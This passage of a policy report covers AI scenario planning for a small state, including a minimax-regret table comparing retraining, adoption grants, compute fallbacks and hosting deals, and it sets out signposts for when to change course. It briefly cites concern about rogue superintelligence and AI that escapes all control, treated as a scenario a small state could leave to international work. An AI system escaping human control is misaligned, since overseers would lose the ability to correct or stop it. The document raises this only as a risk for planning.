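The first Dutch scenario shows how details can distract readers from a scenario's main point. In it, drones set fire to five container ships in Rotterdam, destroying hundreds of Chinese humanoid robots, while President Trump serves a third term after a second attack on the US Capitol. The main point is that open-source AI could give terrorists capabilities that only armies used to have. A reader who finds the third term absurd may dismiss that point too, and one who enjoys the story may prepare for drones and forget about cyberattacks.

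Ministers forget dry scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations chose its five scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking, which is a fair reason as long as nobody treats them as forecasts. A story also reveals practical problems that a list of assumptions would miss, such as the 1,500 unfilled posts in Locked Out.

The best protection is to keep the assumptions separate from the story, as the Canadians did, and to test policies only against the assumptions and numbers. Planners can also write a second version with a different trigger. If replacing the pipeline attack with a trade dispute makes a proposed policy fail, the policy depended on an invented detail.

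### Do extreme scenarios crowd out likelier troubles?

Teknologirådet and NIM report this objection in their own study of superintelligence. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect practical obstacles to slow the use of AI, argue that debates about superintelligence distract people from present problems, including data security, copyright and the concentration of power. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who expects rapid progress, also worries that the topic takes attention away from cyberattacks and disinformation.

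The objection applies to the Norwegian scenarios, because all four assume superintelligence within five years and none describes a Norway where Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Other small states could have the same problem. If a state had 50 officials working on AI and 20 of them spent the winter on rogue superintelligence, perhaps nobody would notice that the hospitals had no backup for their booking system.

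That is a good reason to limit the number of extreme scenarios, but not to leave them out. AI progressed much faster in 2026 than most people expected, while Danish and Norwegian employment data show that its effects on work can lag far behind its abilities, so a government has to be ready for both rapid progress and delayed effects. In *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen*, Jørgenrud (2026) reports that Norway's government now takes the most extreme possibilities seriously, from biological weapons to AI that escapes all control.

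Preparing for an extreme scenario can also help with ordinary problems. One participant in Ottawa compared it to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams and deliveries. The example state's hospitals would need a tested telephone desk in Locked Out, and also if a builder cut through a cable. But a small state can do little by itself to stop a rogue superintelligence, so it could leave that scenario to joint work with other countries and spend its own officials' time on the four it has.

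## Testing policies and deciding when to change course

Ministers can use scenarios to make decisions by comparing how each policy would perform in them. No policy is likely to be best in all four of the example state's scenarios, so the government needs a way to choose one it won't badly regret in any of them.

### Regret

Regret is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best available policy would have done there. For policy *p* in scenario *s*:

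Regret(*p*, *s*) = highest score of any policy in *s* − score of *p* in *s*

Planners find each policy's largest regret across the scenarios, then choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule, called minimax regret, in 1951. It doesn't require probabilities, which the example state's scenarios don't have.

Suppose the state has about €60 million to spend from 2027 to 2030 and is considering five ways to spend it. The score is the country's gain by the end of 2030 compared with current policy, after costs. A job for someone who would otherwise be out of work counts as one year's pay, €30,000. All the assumptions are illustrative:

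- A fallback: 1,000 AI chips that can run an open-weight assistant for all officials, at €58 million over four years. It earns nothing while foreign models stay cheap and available.
- An access agreement: cheap electricity for a foreign 100-megawatt data centre from 2029, in return for the best models on the same terms as American firms get. A discount of €20 per megawatt-hour costs €17.5 million a year. In Locked Out, the agreement keeps three service centres open, which is worth €135 million. In Priced Out, the crash stops the project before the government has paid anything.
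- Adoption grants: €10,000 for each of 6,000 small firms. Each firm gains €20,000 in Slow Road, €5,000 in Priced Out, €25,000 in Flood and €10,000 in Locked Out.
- Retraining: up to 12,000 places at €5,000 each. It leads to a job for 42% of trainees, or 16% in Flood, where AI can soon do the new jobs too. In Slow Road, only 4,000 people need a place.
- A joint model: a €60 million stake in a frontier model that several countries build together. The project takes four years, so it earns nothing by the end of 2030.

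The table gives each score in millions of euros, with the regret in brackets:

| Policy | Slow Road | Priced Out | Flood | Locked Out | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | −58 (118) | +26 (65) | −58 (148) | +7 (93) | 148 |
| Access agreement | −35 (95) | 0 (91) | −35 (125) | +100 (0) | 125 |
| Adoption grants | +60 (0) | −30 (121) | +90 (0) | 0 (100) | 121 |
| Retraining | +30 (30) | +91 (0) | −2 (92) | +91 (9) | **92** |
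| Joint model | −60 (120) | −60 (151) | −60 (150) | −60 (160) | 160 |

Retraining has the smallest worst-case regret, although adoption grants do better in two of the four scenarios. This result depends heavily on the guess that each firm would gain €25,000 in Flood. If the gain were €40,000, the grants would score +180 there, the worst regret for retraining would rise to 182, and the grants would rank first. The ranking changes at just under €30,000 per firm, so a pilot with a few hundred firms could be more useful than a long debate about the other numbers.

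Retraining would still rank first after some changes that look important. One is Washington overriding the access agreement, which would cut the agreement's score in Locked Out from +100 to −35. Another is ministers removing Flood from the table because they find it too far-fetched.

Combining policies often does better than choosing one. Splitting the money equally between retraining and grants would reduce the worst regret from €92 million to about €61 million. The table also makes cheap insurance look worse than it is. A 200-chip fallback costs only €18 million, which leaves €42 million for other policies. It gains €8 million in Priced Out and €11 million in Locked Out, but those figures leave out the 60,000 delayed hospital appointments in Locked Out. A cabinet that cares more about the appointments than about the money should score them separately.

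### Access in return for hosting

Leicht's *Cut Off* proposes agreements like the one in the table. US allies would offer data centres cheap or guaranteed electricity, and in return the companies would sign contracts to keep supplying their best models. A company that broke its contract could lose the electricity and be left with an expensive data centre it couldn't use.

In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested offering about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years. No existing deal includes such a guarantee of access. The offer is attractive because building in the United States is getting harder. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as growing constraints there, but also notes that Gulf states are courting developers with energy and capital.

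A one-gigawatt data centre is too big for the example state. It would use up to 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than all of Latvia uses, with its slightly under 2 million people. The state could host a 100-megawatt one, but would then have much less to bargain with.

Leicht recommends making the deal with a lab rather than with Washington, which may reopen an agreement over something unrelated. For example, Washington brought food-safety standards into talks on a technology deal with the UK. The lab would promise parity, meaning local firms could buy whatever American firms can buy. Parity would not have helped in June 2026, when Americans lost access too, and it doesn't protect against price rises that Americans also face.

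The strongest objection is that the US government can override the contract just when access matters most. Leicht replies that if the government lets every American company use a model, it can't be very worried about the model's dangers and has little reason to refuse an ally. This is convincing when the motive for overriding the contract is commercial, but less so after an incident like the pipeline attack in Locked Out. Leicht accepts that access to the most sensitive models would also require shared security standards, which would inevitably cover a country's ties to China.

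A government with no data centre to offer can still negotiate as a buyer. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three risks that need different protections. A supplier may raise its prices, so the buyer should be able to switch. It may ration supply when computing power is scarce, so the buyer should have providers in several countries. Or it may cut the buyer off, so the buyer should have secure machines at home and a friendly developer to turn to, even if that developer's models are behind the frontier. The first two protections mostly take the time of lawyers and engineers, so even a very small state can arrange them.

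### Alignment, specialisation and leverage

Aligning with one superpower costs little money. Chatham House describes this as committing fully to American or Chinese AI in return for guaranteed access, lower costs and better security. It recommends a written agreement that specifies when either side may suspend it, and enough domestic expertise to leave if the terms get worse. Chatham House's example is the United Arab Emirates, which had capital and energy to bargain with. Most small states have less to offer, so they may have to accept whatever terms they get.

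The main drawback of alignment is lost freedom. Brookings describes a draft American letter to countries that had endorsed a US statement on AI. The letter warned that membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the US government would send it. If Washington took that position, a small state might have to choose between the American group and a regional project to share computing power.

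Specialisation, also on Chatham House's list, means becoming very hard to replace in one part of the AI supply chain. Winter-Levy and colleagues make the strongest case for it, arguing that such a position is valuable in almost every technological future and most valuable in the futures that are most threatening to a country. A US government that needs a country's machines or materials will be more reluctant to cut it off.

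That may be true for countries that already have such a position, but it's hard to acquire one. Winter-Levy and colleagues point to Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s and would be worse off today if it hadn't. Readers hear less about the countries that chose the wrong industry. Chatham House admits that nobody knows which companies will be this important in the 2030s. Even a strong position may not bring much influence. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Europe's main strategic levers provide only limited influence, even though Europe has the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

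RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) gives more realistic examples. Switzerland built its AI research on an existing strength in pharmaceuticals, and Singapore has more than 25 undersea cables and over 70 data centres. Both countries started with an industry or location that others already valued. The example state could spend a few months looking for similar strengths and should protect any it finds, but it shouldn't spend hundreds of millions of euros trying to create one from nothing.

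### A joint frontier model

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, argues that countries outside the United States and China could train a model together. It compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. The countries would share the large fixed cost of training, then each run the model on its own machines. CERN and Airbus show that countries can pool money and expertise for a long time. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

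The article doesn't give a budget, but in the interview Leicht estimates $500 billion over four years and about 3 million advanced chips. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which the article counts among Europe's resources, has 24,000. Leicht would include the EU, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan, which together produce roughly $35 trillion a year. If they shared the cost in proportion to GDP, the example state would pay 0.2%, or about €860 million, which is 14 times the budget in the regret table.

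Leicht doubts that the project will happen. Finance ministries would have to commit the money without a clear way to earn it back, and the project would depend on American chips and coding tools that Washington could withhold. The first six months of delay would also add at least $100 billion to the cost. Building a cheaper model a few months behind the frontier would not solve Leicht's main worry, that the leaders could use even a short lead to pull further ahead.

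But Leicht also concedes that these countries can be certain of access only if they have a frontier model of their own, and that every other strategy is a hedge. Two things would change Leicht's mind about the project: hosting deals failing, perhaps because Washington blocked them, and governments really wanting to pay. A small state can wait for the same signs. Its 0.2% would not decide whether the project went ahead, so it has little reason to commit before the large members do.

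### Faster adoption

Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Woodward and Rogoyski report a similar conclusion from the Tony Blair Institute, that states will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI they can get. Adoption suits small states because a tax office, for example, doesn't need a large home market to use AI well. A state can also start by spending €1 million and stop if the results are poor.

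However, each successful adoption creates another system that can fail when a supplier leaves. The grants lose money in Priced Out and only break even in Locked Out, and the table excludes the harm to a firm that has already let its bookkeeper go. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests separating tasks for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need frontier AI. The state could readily fund the first kind, since an open-weight model can take over if the supplier leaves, but require a tested backup for the second.

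### The layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several modest protections instead of one large project. A state would negotiate guarantees of access, run some models on machines it controls, adapt open-weight models to its language, share larger facilities with its neighbours, train specialists and keep up basic cybersecurity. They give rough costs for the main parts:

| Part of the strategy | Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate | Example state, four years |
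|---|---|---|
| Computers to run models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | $50 million |
| A model adapted to the national language | Under $10 million | $5 million |
| Independent testing and specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year | $80 million |

The total is $135 million, or about €116 million, which the example state can afford, but it probably can't hire enough specialists. The testing budget would pay for about 170 of them at €100,000 each, more than three times as many as the state now has working on AI. The state could share a testing centre with several neighbours and keep a few people in the country to test models in its own language.

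Woodward and Rogoyski advise every organisation to have at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, and an open-weight model as a fallback. For frontier models, that effectively means one American supplier and one Chinese supplier, which few US allies would accept for sensitive work. This makes the fallback more important, but it also carries political risk. In July 2026, the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. They therefore recommend storing the model's parameters domestically. Moonshot advises running Kimi K3 on at least 64 chips, so the 200-chip cluster could hold three copies.

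Of these proposals, the strategy suits a small state best because each part is useful without the others. Its main weakness is that it protects computer systems much better than it protects workers. In Flood, the example state would have reliable models but 100,000 people without jobs, so it would still need retraining and income support policies.

### Advice that fails at small scale

Advice for middle powers tends to fail in a small state when following it takes as much work there as in a larger country. Chatham House recommends that some countries hedge, for example by combining American cloud services, European privacy tools, Chinese hardware and their own models. Making these work together takes almost as much effort for a country of 2 million people as for one of 120 million. Chatham House says the approach best suits countries with deep technical expertise, such as Japan and Singapore.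 The example state could manage two interchangeable models, but not a system built from rival countries' parts.

Other advice assumes a large domestic market. Chatham House wants governments to be able to block foreign takeovers of important AI companies and cites Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014 as a strategic loss for the UK. In a country of 2 million, a promising company may have no local buyer and few local customers. Founders who expect the government to block a sale could move abroad before they have anything to sell. A government could instead ask the buyer to keep the research team in the country for several years.

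Brookings' plan for large-scale public purchasing fails for the same reason, as does any attempt to support a national champion by making officials use its products. Leicht warns that such champions fail slowly because ministers who have spent money on one keep waiting for it to succeed. The advice that works for countries of any size is mostly about knowing what they depend on and writing better contracts.

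### Regulation without developers

States without frontier labs have written many AI rules but require very little of the companies that build the models. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules for general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, across four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen have rules or guidance in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions are legally binding.

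Most of the rules apply to organisations that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, and existing regulators usually enforce them. The bans cover uses of AI nearly four times as often as AI capabilities. Several countries have set up bodies to test models, but almost none of these bodies can act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally requires developers to test their models. Singapore and Switzerland are the only clear small states among the 20 jurisdictions, so the typical small state may well require even less.

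EU membership gives a small state protection it could not get alone. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A developer that ignored a testing law in the example state would lose 2 million potential customers, but one that ignored the same law in the EU could lose about 450 million. Leicht is sceptical of this protection because, as Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, the EU has repeatedly delayed the Act and enforcing it against American companies is politically difficult.

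Countries outside the EU may benefit from its rules without adopting them. If a developer makes a model safer to satisfy the EU, it will probably sell the same model everywhere. But the developer can instead leave the model unchanged and write extra documents only for European customers. Schwab and colleagues report both arguments, and which is right probably depends on the rule.

A small state outside the EU should regulate the use of AI and leave the testing of frontier models to others. It can require hospital suppliers to name the models in their products, and require banks to prove that they can switch to a different model. It can also accept documents written for EU regulators, so that developers have no extra paperwork. Requiring its own tests would be risky, because a lab might decide that the market was too small to justify the expense.

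### What to do now and what to hold back

The example state should begin with measures that are worth their cost in all four scenarios:

- fix default passwords and missing software updates, which Woodward and Rogoyski think almost certainly buys more protection per pound than training a model
- carry out the dependency audit of public services and repeat its tests every year
- write contracts that let ministries change models and give them notice of any withdrawal
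- download a good open-weight model and replace it with a newer one every six months
- open the first 4,000 retraining places, which even Slow Road would fill.

The 200-chip cluster also belongs in this group, even though it loses €18 million in Slow Road and Flood. If the state waits to see whether it needs the chips, it may be unable to get them in time.

Other policies are worth preparing now but not yet funding in full. The labour ministry can design courses for another 8,000 people and draft a law on temporary income support. The energy ministry can choose a site for a data centre and find out what a grid connection would cost, so that the government can make a serious offer when a lab is looking for capacity. The procurement agency can agree a price for 800 more chips without ordering them. This preparation might cost a few million euros and could save a year or more.

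The remaining policies are bets, because each does well only in a particular future. They include the joint model, a gigawatt data centre, exclusive alignment with one power, an entirely new industrial speciality, and cutting 1,500 official posts because AI assistants are saving time. A government may have good reason to make one of these bets, but it should write down which scenario the bet depends on and how large a loss it could bear.

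### Signposts

A signpost is an observable event or measurement, chosen in advance, that shows which scenario is becoming more likely. It needs a source, a threshold, an office that monitors it and an action to take when the threshold is crossed. Without the last two, officials may notice a change and assume someone else is dealing with it.

| Signpost and source | Threshold | Responsible office | Action |
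|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted releases, from labs' announcements | A leading lab sells its best model only to selected customers | Foreign ministry | Apply for access for hospitals and the power grid; test every fallback within 30 days |
| Price of AI assistants, from invoices | €35 per official per month | Finance ministry | Move the 40,000 lightest users to an open-weight assistant |
| Open-weight lag, from British and American tests and a national-language test | More than 12 months in two tests in a row | Digital ministry | List the services that need a frontier model and negotiate for those first |
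| Chip delivery time, from three suppliers' quotes | More than 9 months | Procurement agency | Order the other 800 chips |
| Pace of AI progress, from METR's measurements | Task length doubles in under two months, twice in a row | Scenario team | Revise all four scenarios within six weeks |
| Jobs for people under 30, from payroll records | A 5% fall in a year in exposed occupations compared with others | Labour ministry | Open 4,000 more retraining places |
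| Foreign service centres, from lease dates and talks with owners | Two of the 20 plan to close | Investment agency | Negotiate with the owners; offer 4,000 places in the affected towns |
| Tax from foreign technology companies, from quarterly receipts | 20% above or below forecast | Finance ministry | Save any excess; delay new permanent spending after a shortfall |

Planners should calculate thresholds when possible. A frontier assistant saves a light user 2.5 hours a month, worth €75. An open-weight assistant that saves 80% as much time and costs €20 a month leaves a net gain of €40. The frontier assistant is the better choice only if it costs less than €35 a month. For the 10,000 heaviest users, who save 15 hours a month, the threshold is €110.

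They should also check each signpost against past events. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April 2026 would have triggered the first signpost about two months before the June order. Leicht drew the right conclusion in May, writing in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". One success doesn't show how often a signpost would raise a false alarm, so early signposts should lead to actions that take little money or effort, such as testing a fallback.

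Some warnings would come too late for the action they should prompt. In Locked Out, a signpost about restricted access would have come too late for the chip order, so the table bases that decision on delivery times.

The cabinet should approve the actions and their funding when it adopts the signposts. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the June order took effect faster than any procurement process could respond. If the foreign ministry has to request a budget after a lab restricts its models, getting approval may take the whole warning period. Ministers can keep the right to stop an action, as long as they give their reasons in writing.

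### Revising the scenarios

The UK's experience suggests that governments should revise AI scenarios much more often than other long-term plans. The Government Office for Science developed its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025. It released a new set on 15 June 2026, three days after the US government's order to Anthropic. The Office replaced the first set, which British departments had used widely, because AI capabilities, investment and adoption had all grown significantly and geopolitics had shifted.

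The example state could check its signposts every three months, update the numbers in its scenarios every six, and rewrite the stories once a year. It should rewrite them sooner if AI progress crosses the threshold in the table. Most updates would be quick, because the state borrows its global trajectories and only has to recalculate the national figures.

A finance ministry can't prepare a budget if the scenarios' assumptions change every few weeks, so the government can base each annual budget on one dated version. Officials would still update the scenarios during the year, but a new version would change the current budget only if a signpost had crossed its threshold.

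Ireland's National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which advises the prime minister, recommends making this part of ordinary government. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026) describes "anticipatory governance", which builds foresight and scenario planning into the policy cycle and uses continuous monitoring to keep a government from getting locked into a technology or policy. NESC also wants the public to debate which values to protect and which trade-offs to accept. This debate is relevant to the regret table, where someone has to decide how much a delayed hospital appointment matters compared with a lost job.

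NESC's report also shows how quickly such work becomes outdated. It came out in April 2026 and describes GPT-5.2, from December 2025, as OpenAI's newest version. Two months later, OpenAI was previewing GPT-5.6. The Council's advice on how to govern doesn't depend on which version is newest, but a scenario that did would already have needed an update.

A small administration can do the work with three full-time people: an economist, someone who can test AI models, and a coordinator who knows the ministries. Six ministries would each lend a named official for half a day a week, which adds three working days a week. The team should work for the cabinet office, because a digital ministry might find it hard to report that its own programme was failing. Universities can check the calculations, and neighbouring countries can share the work of following AI labs and foreign regulations.

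The coordinator should also keep a public list of the decisions that the scenarios have changed. If the list is still empty after two years, the government should reassign the three people to other work.
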